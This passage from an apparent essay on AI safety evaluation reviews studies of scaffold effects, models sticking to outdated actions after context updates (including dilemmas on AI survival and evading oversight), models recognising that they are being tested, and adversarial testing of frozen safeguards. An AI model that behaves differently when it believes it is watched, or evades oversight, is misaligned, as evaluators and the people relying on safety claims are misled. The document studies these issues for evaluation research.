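Gringras built the tests mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks for independent replication. Excluding Opus from the results, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points. The study doesn't show that map-reduce makes a model more willing to do harm, since a model that has lost the answer options may be answering a different question. But a customer who runs the model in that scaffold still gets those answers, so a safety claim must include the scaffold as part of the context.

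### Updates that reverse the right action

Sometimes new information makes the usual safe action harmful. An agent that normally shouldn't interfere with running programs ought to stop one that is encrypting a company's files for ransom. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* measures how often models stick to the original action after such an update, counting only cases they got right beforehand.

The researchers gave 12 models 351 pairs of safety dilemmas. In 126, an AI's survival conflicted with human safety, 125 concerned scarce resources, and 100 tested whether an AI would evade oversight to protect its goals. For comparison, they wrote similar updates for 200 questions about common sense. Here are the shares of cases in which models stuck to an answer that was no longer right:

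| Model | Safety dilemmas | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.4% | 15.1% |

Every model did worse on safety than on common sense, though Qwen's difference of 0.8 points is too small to mean much. Scores without the update were a poor guide to performance with it. All 12 models got more than 90% of the resource dilemmas right without the update, but kept the old answer in 13.7% to 90.0% of cases after it.

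Most of the models had understood the update. The researchers analysed 121 written explanations of wrong answers from 11 models. Ten of the models mentioned the new information every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 59% of cases. In 76% of the explanations, the model ruled out that kind of action whatever the situation. The paper treats this as a fault, and it is one in these dilemmas because the updates are true, but an opponent can write a false update. A model that believes every update would do well on this test and could be easy to deceive, while one that believes none would resist false updates but wrongly reject true ones. A fuller test would mix true and false updates and report the failure rate for each, as the table does for pharmacists and the public.

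In a further test with 24 scenarios for AI agents, standard guardrails that judge each action by itself caught none of the harmful choices. A checker that also considered the current situation caught all 24 and raised no false alarms on correct interventions. A perfect score on 24 cases is still compatible with missing up to about 12% of similar ones.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This belief is then part of the context, and a guarantee based on tests covers only contexts in which the model believes it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 99% of them. Only the other 30 are evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those contexts is 9.5%, not 0.1%. Gringras raises a related doubt about tests for scheming,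 in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Such tests rely on the assumption that the format doesn't matter, which the study didn't check.

Developers can reply that models recognise tests much less often when the test data is realistic. GPT-5.2, for example, took OpenAI's replayed conversations for evaluations roughly 5% of the time, about as often as it did real conversations. If a model recognised only 5% of the 3,000 tests, the remaining 2,850 would support a bound of about 0.1%.

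Replaying real conversations works well for testing ordinary use, but less well for opponents and rare dangers. The replayed conversations contain users' reactions to the previous model, so an opponent in them can't adapt to the new one. Requests that could lead to a catastrophe are also rare in real data, so testers have to write most of them, and these may be easier for a model to recognise as tests. A model asked to label a transcript may also miss cues that affect its behaviour.

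#### Evidence that a guarantee transfers

To check whether recognizing a test changes how a system behaves, researchers could write each request in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. If the failure rates for a given kind of harm agree within a stated margin, recognition probably has little effect on that kind of harm. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 requests in each version, and detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would take about 235,000.

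Developers could also publish a forecast for each context and each scaffold before release, then compare it with what happens in use. OpenAI has done this for averages. A forecast that also held in the less common contexts would be better evidence of transfer, especially if it predicted a change from the previous model.

To test against opponents, the developer would have to freeze the safeguard, then let outside testers adapt their attacks to it within stated limits on time and number of attempts. The developer would report the share of whole sessions in which the testers succeeded. If they failed in all of 60 independent sessions, the success rate for such testers would be at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. That figure would not cover opponents with more skill or patience, and the developer would need to run new sessions as attackers learned from one another.
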